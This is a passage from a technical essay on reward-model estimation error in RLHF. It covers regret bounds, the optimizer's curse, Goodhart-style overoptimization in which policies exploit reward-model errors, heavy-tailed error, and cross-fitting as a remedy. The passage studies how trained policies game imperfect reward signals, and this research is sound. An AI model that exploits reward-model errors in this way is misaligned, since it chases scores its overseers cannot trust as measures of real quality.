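If the reward model is well specified, the squared reward error shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Regret should then shrink at the same rate, while the random error in the predicted score shrinks only as 1/√n. A hundred times as many comparisons would cut regret by a factor of 100 and the random error by a factor of 10.

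Earlier theory bounded regret by the average size of the reward error, so reaching a regret of ε seemed to take on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) use the curvature that the KL penalty gives the objective to reduce this to the order of 1/(βε), provided the comparisons cover the responses well enough. They also prove that no method can improve on the smaller of the two rates in the worst case. The saving disappears once β is about as small as the target regret, because regret then grows too steeply with reward error for the small-error argument to help.

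Their central lemma expresses regret as 1/β times the within-prompt variance of the reward error, under a policy trained on a mixture of r̂ and r*. They state it as an equality, but reading it as an upper bound is safer. In the Gaussian example, that variance is 0.25 for every mixture, so the lemma read as an equality would give a regret of 0.5, twice the exact value of 0.25.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound with the smaller constant. In the notation used here, it is

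regret ≤ (1/(2β)) × coverage factor × Var_ρ(δ),

where ρ is the distribution of the responses that people labelled. To find the coverage factor, consider every policy on the path from π̂ to π*, and take the largest ratio between the probability that any of them gives a response and its probability under ρ. Unlike the small-error formula, this bound holds for errors of any size, but the coverage factor can be enormous.

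### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the overstated prediction the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler's paper of that name (2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to come out on top if its estimate is too high.

Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. Regret is zero because all the options are equally good, but the curse can still make the prediction much too high.

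Disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because luck matters less. With gaps of 1 between the options, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. With gaps of 3, the analyst picks the best one 98% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.07. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* their original article, which had reported an average disappointment of 0.22 for gaps of 1.

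KL-penalized training is a softer version of the same selection, because it shifts probability toward all the high-scoring responses instead of picking one. The resulting disappointment is Var(δ)/β. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, is closer to the original problem. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for it that depends on the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variance that reflects true quality. In the Gaussian example, the reliability is 1/1.25, or 80%. With 16 responses, the winning score averages 1.97 and its true reward averages 1.58, so 80% of the predicted gain is real, as with the trained policy.

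Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to shrink each estimate toward what the analyst would have expected beforehand. In the Gaussian example, this means multiplying every score by 0.8. Doing this after the policy has been trained lowers the predicted gain from 2.5 to the correct 2.0 and changes nothing else.

Training on the shrunken scores changes the policy in the same way as raising β from 0.5 to 0.625, because multiplying every score by a constant is equivalent to dividing β by it. The true gain falls to 1.6, but the policy stays closer to the reference, and regret at the original β drops from 0.25 to 0.20. No other rescaling reduces regret further. That would require information about which responses the reward model overrates. A uniform correction for noise can therefore fully correct the prediction but remove only a fifth of the regret.

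Evaluating a policy with the model used to choose it is also common outside language models. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the predicted value can be far too high even when the model fits its training data very accurately. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found 55 papers published in *Management Science* over a decade that reported the benefits of a learned policy. All but two used a predictive model to estimate outcomes under the policy.

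Bastani and colleagues then simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still estimated employment gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range estimated in real studies. Their simulation also involves bias, so common safeguards, including sample splitting, don't prevent these false gains. Reporting a language model's average score under the reward model used to train it is the same kind of evaluation.

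### A linear reward

The size of Var(δ) depends on what the comparisons measured and on what the policy writes. For the linear reward model, δ = φ(x, y)·(ω̂ − ω), and the variance over responses to a prompt depends on the covariance of their features. Let Σ_ω be the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, which describes how much they would vary from one batch of comparisons to another. Averaging the small-error formula over batches gives

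expected regret ≈ tr(Σ_ω·Cov_π*(φ))/(2β),

where Cov_π*(φ) is the within-prompt covariance of the features under π*, averaged over prompts, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This too is a derivation made here. If the features are uncorrelated and the errors in their weights are too, it amounts to multiplying the variance of each weight by the variance of its feature among π*'s responses, adding up the products, and dividing by 2β. An uncertain weight does no harm if its feature never varies among the responses the policy might give.

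The formula accounts only for noise in the estimated weights. If the weights are also biased, the squared bias adds to the regret in the same way. A relevant feature missing from φ adds an error that Σ_ω doesn't include.

Liu and colleagues show how Σ_ω depends on the comparisons, which is the published half of the calculation. Each comparison contributes information equal to σ(gap)·(1 − σ(gap)) times the squared difference in features, where the gap is the difference between the two rewards. Σ_ω is approximately the inverse of the total information from all n comparisons. A comparison provides no information about a feature's weight if both responses have the same value of that feature. A comparison with an obvious answer provides little information. At a reward gap of 3, it provides less than a fifth as much as an evenly matched comparison with the same difference in features.

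If both responses in each comparison come from π* and have similar rewards, the formula reduces to d/(βn), where d is the number of features. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, expected regret is about 0.08 at β = 0.5 and about 0.41 at β = 0.1.

### Why coverage matters

In practice the comparisons usually come from the reference policy or an older model, so their features vary differently from those of π*'s responses. For example, how much a response flatters the user might have a variance of 1 among π*'s responses but only 0.01 among the compared ones. The variance of that feature's estimated weight would then be a hundred times as large as if the comparisons had matched π*, and the feature would contribute a hundred times as much regret. If 41 of the 4,096 features (1%) were like this, total regret would roughly double.

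If a feature never varies within the compared pairs, the data provide no information about its weight. The weight then depends on the starting values or on how the developers constrained the fit, so the problem becomes one of bias.

Lowering β makes coverage more important because it divides the same variance by a smaller number and moves π* further from the responses that annotators saw. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a response can be up to e^(1/β) times as likely under π* as under the reference policy.

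Poor coverage can also make the small-error formula useless. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe a simple case in which a model nearly always gives a good answer, with a true reward of 0. It rarely gives a bad one, with a true reward of −1, but the automated judge scores the bad answer higher. If bad answers have a probability of 1% and a score of +1, and β = 0.2, the judge's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is only 0.04, but the trained policy gives bad answers 60% of the time.

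The exact regret is 1.02, but the small-error formula gives 0.0007. The formula averages over π*'s responses, and π* almost never gives a bad answer, so the error on bad answers barely affects the result. The formula also requires errors to be small relative to β, and the error on bad answers is ten times β. A thousand labels on the reference policy's responses would include only about ten bad answers. If correcting the score of one bad answer doesn't correct the others, as Dandapanthula and colleagues assume, most would remain overrated. They show that labelling responses from a distribution that covers every policy that training might plausibly produce reduces the number of labels needed by a factor on the order of one over the probability of a bad answer.

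*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that coverage of π* alone is both necessary and sufficient for near-optimal learning with a KL penalty. The theorem concerns what a specially designed algorithm can achieve. Ordinary training fails badly in the example, even though the reference policy covers π* almost perfectly. Maximizing r̂ as it stands also requires the data to cover the resulting policy π̂, which is why Dandapanthula and colleagues' coverage factor includes π̂.

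Zhao and colleagues suggest collecting comparisons in two rounds. The first uses responses from the reference policy and needs to be just large enough to bring every reward error below about β. Developers then train an intermediate policy, collect comparisons of its responses, and refit the reward model to both batches. Poor coverage increases the number of comparisons needed only in the first round, and the size of that round doesn't depend on the target regret.

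### Generalization theory

Recent theory on how well preference-trained policies perform on new prompts treats first-step and second-step error separately. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between a policy's measured objective under r̂ and its true one. One part of their bound comes from using a limited number of prompts and responses, and it shrinks as developers sample more. Another comes from limiting extreme values in the KL penalty, as training code often does. The part due to reward error is at most

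√(1 + χ²) × (root mean squared reward error on the reward model's training distribution),

where χ² measures how far the policy's responses have moved from that distribution.

This bound on optimism is first-order in the reward error, so halving the error halves the bound. It holds for errors of any shape, so it can be very loose. In the Gaussian example with β = 0.5 and training data from the reference policy, the bound is 6.1, about twelve times the actual optimism of 0.5.

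In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) study the second step alone by assuming that the true rewards are available. They use a linear reward and policies of the matching exponential form. They prove that if the prompts are diverse enough for the responses to vary in every feature direction, a finite number of prompts is very likely to be enough for exact optimization to recover the true weights. With less diverse prompts, they bound the regret by a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n now counts prompts. In the diverse case, if estimates replaced the true rewards, first-step error would again be the only source of regret.

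## Does reward overoptimization look like first-step estimation error?

If the noise in a reward model is normally distributed and independent of the true reward, it can slow a policy's improvement but can't reverse it, as the Gaussian example showed. In practice, the improvement often reverses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures when this happens and how it depends on the reward model. Its results offer a test of how much overoptimization comes from first-step estimation error.

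### An experiment with a known true reward

Tracking true reward throughout training would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back 10,000 pairs as a test set, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and scored its responses with the gold model.

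Some runs used reinforcement learning with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, mostly without a KL penalty. Others used best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters alone but still changes the distribution of the final responses. The standard formula for its divergence from the reference policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This formula gives 1.84 for n = 16, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, the largest n in the experiment. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. It is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n is.

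### The measured curves

Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average score to zero and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R then followed

- R = d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- R = d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly they turn into losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to zero, because its slope there is infinite. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to 60,000, so its accuracy in the larger range is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data.

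The curves average over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small reward model was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado. The small model gave it 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55.

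Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so KL is a poor way to compare them. The two methods looked more alike in a plot of the gold score against the score that the policy was trained on.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning made the policy end up closer to the reference policy. At any given divergence from the reference, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. This suggests that the penalty limits how far the policy optimizes for errors in the reward model but doesn't correct them. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

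### More comparisons and larger reward models

If overoptimization comes from sampling error in the first step, training the reward model on more comparisons should reduce it. With a 12-million-parameter reward model, more comparisons did lead to higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, however, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. A model that guesses at random has a test loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686, and four passes through the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684. With 8,000 different comparisons, it fell to 0.655. As an economist would expect, only new comparisons added much information. But the usual variance formulas predict steady improvement rather than a threshold.

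Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, based on experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each one reached with best-of-n sampling. For the smallest model, this peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in the peak, log M almost as much, √M 80% and M 57%.

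Their theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, so a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside it. The gain over the reference policy then can't exceed

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by only 24%. This doesn't contradict the 1/n rate for regret, which applies at a fixed β. Aouad and colleagues instead ask how much reward is attainable when developers can optimize as hard as the data allow.

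In Gao and colleagues' experiment, larger reward models also reached higher gold scores when all were trained on 90,000 comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* hardly changed with size, but *b* fell. Sampling error alone doesn't obviously explain this. Bias is a more likely reason, since a model with a few million parameters can't reproduce all the scores of one with 6 billion. But larger models may also learn more from the same comparisons, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

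The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from training, but it peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy and had almost the same optimism. This would be expected if the error lies in the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that larger policies and larger AI judges were both associated with higher gold scores, but its 16 combinations of sizes and training methods are too few to establish a general law.

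### Noise without careless annotators

Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold score as the better one, whereas a Bradley–Terry annotator would sometimes pick the other. Inconsistent labelling therefore can't explain their curves. The 90,000 pairs were a finite sample, however, so some sampling error remained.

Aouad and colleagues tried both kinds of label. Drawing the labels from a Bradley–Terry model changed 33.6% of them. The peak reward still grew roughly with √(log M), although the fit was a little looser. Overoptimization doesn't depend on annotator noise, though the noise does make the first step less precise.

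### Why independent normal noise can't bend the curve

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy of its causes by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in which regressional Goodhart is the kind that noise produces. If true reward and reward error are independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward of a response with score r̂ is

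E[r* | r̂] = E[r*] + (r̂ − E[r*] − E[δ])·Var(r*)/(Var(r*) + Var(δ)).

The last fraction is the reliability of the scores, which was 0.8 in the Gaussian example. More noise makes the fraction smaller but never negative. If noise were the only problem, the gold score would rise whenever the reward model's score did.

The measured gold scores fall, so there must be another cause. Gao and colleagues read the coefficient a as partly reflecting regressional Goodhart, and mostly attribute the coefficient b to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization takes the policy to responses unlike those in the training data, where the score relates differently to quality. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but only because none are long enough to be tedious.

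*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-n sampling can get worse as n grows only if the average true reward of possible responses to a prompt falls somewhere as their score rises. At n = 64, almost half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores, so errors there can greatly reduce the true reward of the selected responses while barely affecting the reward model's average error.

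### Error that is larger for worse responses

Noise can bend the curve if its variance differs across responses. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores good responses perfectly. Its errors on bad responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it doesn't overrate them on average.

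Training multiplies the odds of a good response by exp(1/β − 1/(2β²)). The first term comes from the difference in true reward and the second from the spread of the errors. When β falls below 1/2, the second term is larger and training lowers the odds of a good response, because it shifts probability toward bad responses that happen to have very high scores.

| β | Good responses | Average score | Average true reward |
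|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 62% | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 3.95 | 0.02 |

This is overoptimization from errors that average zero for good and bad responses alike. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a matching result for questions with right and wrong answers. If the scores of right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w, best-of-n first improves and then deteriorates when μ_c > μ_w but σ_w > σ_c. The turning point is roughly at

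n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, that is about 3,000 samples. If the larger standard deviation is 1.5, it is about 7.

First-step sampling error is largest for responses with unusual values on features that varied little in the comparisons. Economists see the same effect in forecasts, which are least precise for cases unlike those in the data. If unusual responses also tend to be bad, sampling error alone could produce a downturn in quality.

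First-step estimation error need not make the true reward peak and then decline. If the features are normally distributed under π_ref, exponential reweighting changes their means linearly in 1/β. The true reward then also rises or falls linearly, without a peak, however noisy the estimated weights are.

### Error with heavy tails

Another possibility is that a few responses have enormous errors. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with such errors, a policy can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and gaining no true reward.

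Suppose one in a billion of the reference policy's responses scores 1,000 through error alone. A policy that gives such responses one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 1 point, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.013. A KL penalty hardly discourages this. But if the error is independent of true reward and has light tails, weakening the penalty makes true reward rise without limit, provided true reward has no upper limit.

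Gui and colleagues work out what happens in best-of-n sampling when true reward is bounded:

| Reward error | Average true reward as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, same variance for all responses | Rises toward the highest possible value |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Rises to a plateau |
| Student-t (heavy tails) | Eventually returns to the starting average |
| Normal, largest variance for bad responses | Can fall below the starting average |

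True reward may start to fall only after more samples than an experiment tests. In the simulations, which used up to 512 samples, it always fell eventually when the errors were Student-t with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the tails are still heavy, but true reward rose throughout.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. A targeted search found high-scoring text, but that text was extremely unlikely under the original policy. Using the best example 1% of the time would have added about 13 units of KL divergence for a gain of about 0.02 points. They conclude that the downturn in Gao and colleagues' curves probably came from dependence between the error and the true reward, but they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier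 tails than the ones they tested.

### Systematic error outside the training data

A reward model can also consistently overrate or underrate a whole type of response. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, which have probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model also rewards something irrelevant, so it scores the rare output highest. Under the original probabilities, score and true value are still positively correlated, so a little optimization helps. With enough optimization, the policy produces only the rare output, and the average true value falls from 0.74 to 0.4.

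Gui and colleagues produced a similar failure by changing only the reward model's input. They took 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with a reward model called Tulu. When the input included both question and answer, accuracy peaked at 64 samples, with no statistically significant fall afterwards. When it included only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 samples and had dropped by 6 percentage points at 256. Masking the question while keeping the usual conversation format almost eliminated the drop, so the unfamiliar format seems to have done more harm than the missing question.

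They also tested 65 combinations of learned reward models and tasks, using existing sets of 32 responses per prompt. Failures among the top-scoring responses were rare, and all involved writing code. But best-of-32 has a KL of at most 2.5, while Gao and colleagues went up to 10, so these tests can't show whether the other reward models would have failed under more optimization.

Systematic error and unequal variance are both more plausible explanations of Gao and colleagues' curves than heavy tails, but we can't tell the two apart from the curves alone. Both problems would be worst for the kinds of response that the comparisons cover poorly, so new comparisons should help most if they use responses sampled from the trained policy.

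### Does repeating both steps help?

In iterated training, developers collect such comparisons from the latest policy's responses after each round, fit a new reward model and train again. Gao and colleagues predicted that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. By this formula, the second round adds 0.69·b·d, the third 0.41·b·d and the fourth 0.29·b·d. The formula applies if a and b stay the same from round to round and each round starts from the policy the last one produced.

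Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. As predicted, the gains shrank, largely levelling off after three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

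The results depended on which policy each round started from, which the formula doesn't account for. Continuing from the last policy worked worst, because a policy that had overoptimized in an early round often failed to recover even with a better reward model. Restarting from the original policy each round was more reliable.

Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of using the data. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond a KL of about 200. Training the fourth reward model on only the newest comparisons prevented this collapse, even though it had no more data than the first. The source of the comparisons therefore mattered independently of their number. Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked better still, as we would expect from sampling error.

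### Accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy weights every pair equally, but optimization depends on particular responses. One of Gui and colleagues' simulated reward models ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet best-of-n sampling against it still led to a downturn.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be bad to train on if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write, because the policy gradient is then close to zero. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of these scores. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is 10 times larger.

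A less accurate reward model with larger gaps between its scores can therefore produce a better policy within a given training time. In some of the paper's experiments, training on such a model worked better than training on the true reward. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses but nearly equal scores to another's.

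The problem here is slow optimization, not first-step error, and correcting the reward estimate wouldn't solve it. Accuracy still has some use. Gui and colleagues found that it was about as good as their own measure, based on top-scoring responses, at predicting where limiting n would help.

### Forecasting the effect of a change in the reward model

If reward error affects a policy through its covariance with the policy's behaviour, developers should be able to predict how a change in the reward model will affect the policy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. They altered how much a reward model favoured headings, lists, closing summaries and links to further resources. Before training, they scored samples of the policy's responses with the original and altered reward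 models. They then predicted that each feature would change in proportion to its within-prompt covariance with the change in score.

After 200 training steps, the direction of change matched the forecast in all 20 cases where the forecasts were consistent across starting policies. These forecasts explained 82% of the changes in headings, lists and length, compared with 50% for a forecast based on how much the score fell when the researchers deleted a feature. The latter missed most of the change in length because the edited models also favoured the longer responses that tend to contain headings.

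The policies moved much less than the exact solution implies. At β = 0.005, a feature should shift by about 200 times the covariance, but the fitted multiples were between 41 and 49. Longer runs also levelled off below the theoretical value. After changes that made formatting more valuable, the policies behaved as if β were 0.003 to 0.007 larger. Formulas for regret and optimism that assume the exact solution may therefore overstate the effects of a very small β.

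Optimism was harder to forecast than behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured optimism as the gap between the original reward model's score and the average score of two stronger models. Over the first 30 steps, the covariance method ranked the edits accurately by their effect on this gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200 the correlation was −0.77, so a developer who had chosen an edit after a short trial would probably have chosen badly. When the team replaced the reward model with one of three others, two of them trained on more data from the same model family, the ranking stayed accurate to the end.

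The reversal was strongest where the policy had moved furthest from its starting point, which was after edits that made headings less valuable. A covariance measured on the starting policy's responses describes only the first part of that movement. In a later test of such an edit, the team measured the covariance again after 400 steps. It had doubled at β = 0.02 and changed sign at β = 0.005.

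## Does cross-fitting reward models help?

A reward model that fits its training comparisons closely also fits some of their noise. If an annotator clicks the wrong response, a flexible model can learn to score that response higher, and the score then seems to confirm the mistake. Economists call this problem own-observation bias. Their standard remedy is cross-fitting, which scores each observation with a model that never trained on it.

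*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes regularization bias from own-observation bias. Regularization bias arises because the methods that keep a flexible model from overfitting also pull its estimates toward something simpler. Own-observation bias arises when the first-step error is correlated with the data in the second step, usually because both steps use the same sample. Cross-fitting removes only own-observation bias. Economists deal with regularization bias by redesigning the second step so that small first-step errors barely affect it.

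Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs of equally good responses and choose by tossing a coin. A reward model that has memorized their choices scores the preferred response higher in every pair. Despite this perfect agreement with the labels, a developer who keeps only the higher-scoring responses as training examples is selecting them by coin toss. A model trained on other pairs would agree with about half of these labels, which would show that its scores are useless here.

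In a least-squares regression with d features and n observations, the share of an observation's own noise that ends up in its fitted value averages d/n. With 4,096 features, that is about 4% for 100,000 observations and 41% for 10,000. No such simple formula exists for a neural network whose layers all change during training, so the amount of memorization has to be measured in experiments.

### What reward models memorize

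In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on different subsets of PRISM, which has about 58,000 pairs, and did the same with a second dataset of 137,000 pairs. Each pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets, so they could compare how well the model predicted an annotator's choice with and without having trained on that pair.

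Training on a pair nearly always improved the prediction for that pair, but large improvements were rare because the model already predicted most choices well from other data. Own-observation bias is therefore probably concentrated in a minority of pairs.

In PRISM, many of those pairs had a very short preferred response, sometimes a single word. The reward model had learned that longer answers are better, so it had to memorize these exceptions. It also tended to memorize cases in which annotators preferred a refusal. On pairs it hadn't trained on, it applied the general rules. Cross-fitted scores would therefore contain less label noise but show more of the model's bias toward length and compliance, which memorized exceptions partly hide.

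Developers usually limit memorization by training briefly. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on Cohere's language model of that name, describes a collapse in reward model performance on a second pass through the training data.

### The K-fold procedure

To cross-fit a reward model with K = 5, a developer would do the following:

1. Group the comparisons by prompt, put near-identical prompts in the same group, and assign the groups at random to five folds. If the model might memorize individual annotators' habits, keep each annotator's comparisons together too, as Verhoeven and colleagues did.
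2. Train five reward models from the same starting point, each on four of the folds. Decide when to stop training using only those four folds.
3. Score every response to a prompt with the model that didn't train on that prompt's fold.
4. Put the five models' scores on one scale.
5. Use these scores in the second step. For prompts outside all the folds, average the five models.

The fourth step has two parts, since models can differ in the level and the spread of their scores. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) corrects the level by subtracting each model's average score on a common set of several thousand samples. This correction matters for comparing scores across prompts but not for policy training.

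Differences in spread do affect training. If one model's score gaps are 20% larger than another's, a policy trained at β = 0.1 behaves on that model's prompts as if β were 0.083. To correct this, a developer can set aside a few thousand comparisons and fit one multiplier per model so that σ(multiplier × score gap) best predicts the annotators' choices. Fitting a single number to thousands of comparisons carries little risk of memorization.

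Cross-fitting makes each reward model noisier because it trains on less data. If the variance of the reward error is proportional to 1/n and training takes one pass through the data, the costs are:

| Folds | Data for each model | Increase in error variance | Total compute, in full training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 80% | 25% | 4 |
| 10 | 90% | 11% | 9 |

By the small-error formula, the regret due to noise is proportional to the variance. Five-fold cross-fitting is therefore worthwhile for policy training only if own-observation bias does more harm than a 25% increase in that regret. Compute is also a constraint. Verhoeven and colleagues used a small model and a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but compute still limited them to leaving each pair out five times.

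### Where the bias can arise

*Optimal multi-action treatment allocation* (Ahrens, Stampi-Bombelli and colleagues, 2024) uses cross-fitting where own-observation bias is a direct threat. The city of Zurich sent immigrants one of three letters encouraging them to apply for citizenship, and the researchers used the results to work out who should get which letter. The first step predicts people's responses to the letters, and the second uses the same people's actual responses to choose a policy. If the predictions were fitted to the noise in those responses, the second step would count that noise again.

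The second step of ordinary preference-based training uses no labels, so the threat depends on which responses the reward model scores.

Cross-fitting helps most when developers score the same responses that were labelled. *Command A* describes using several reward models to relabel about 4 million lower-quality samples. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimates the strength of each preference in the dataset, then reverses or softens the labels that look wrong. If the models that make these estimates trained on the same pairs, a memorized mistake will look like a strong and correct preference. Cross-fitting is well suited to correcting labels in this way, and to choosing the best labelled responses for fine-tuning.

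The bias should be weaker when the policy writes new responses to prompts from the comparison data. The reward model may still have memorized which answer to a prompt won, and so overrate new answers that resemble it. Reusing prompts this way has been common. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* combines 137,000 prompts from the comparisons with 369,000 written by a language model. Policies learned about equally efficiently from both kinds of prompt, so there is no sign of a large effect in either direction.

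*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) also suggests that little of the reward model's training data reaches the policy through reward scores. After reinforcement learning, policies rarely reproduced code from that data, probably because a score conveys so little information. But a policy could learn from a distorted score without copying the text that caused the distortion.

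Own-observation bias doesn't arise when the policy is trained on prompts the reward model hasn't seen. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* used 80% of the samples to train reward models and the other 20% to train policies, and its results were nearly identical on the policies' training prompts and the test prompts. The reward models had seen neither group, so this comparison can't show what effect reusing prompts would have had. Still, developers with plenty of prompts can avoid own-observation bias in the policy step by training the reward model and the policy on separate prompts, which requires no extra reward models.

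### Overfitting to rare comparisons

New prompts don't make the reward model more accurate. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a single misleading comparison can lead a policy to choose a worse response. In its example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first two 1,000 times but compare the first and third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its reward is infinitely higher than that of the first, and a policy trained without a strong KL penalty will choose it.

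Cross-fitting gives little protection. Suppose the third response is written in a style that occurs only once in the data. With five folds, four of the reward models will have trained on the misleading comparison and will overrate that style on all the other prompts.

Stopping early works better in this example. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, one step of gradient descent makes each response's score proportional to its wins minus its losses. The first response would typically have about 460 more wins than losses, compared with 1 for the third, so the first still ranks highest.

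Their own method, iterative data smoothing, goes through the data repeatedly and, after each pass, replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the probability that the model now predicts. For language models, they used a weight of 0.7 on the prediction, so a label of 1 becomes 0.69 if the model predicts 0.55. Frequently compared responses get accurate scores quickly, before their labels have changed much. For rarely compared responses, the labels soften first, so the scores stay near their starting values. In the team's simplified mathematical model, all scores would eventually become equal again if training never stopped, so this method also depends on stopping in time.

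Zhu and colleagues tested smoothing on reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, using a 6-billion-parameter gold model to label the comparisons. Ordinary reward models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the loss of the smoothed ones kept falling. The team then trained 125-million-parameter policies against the version of each reward model with the lowest validation loss. The gold reward started to fall after a few thousand steps with ordinary reward models but kept rising with smoothed ones.

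The ordinary reward models had also stopped at their best point, so avoiding extra passes doesn't fully explain the gain. The gain suggests that noise from poorly covered comparisons contributes to overoptimization, though Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may contribute too. Smoothing changes the reward model and therefore the policy, whereas cross-fitting mainly changes which scores a developer can trust.

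### Two reward models from separate data

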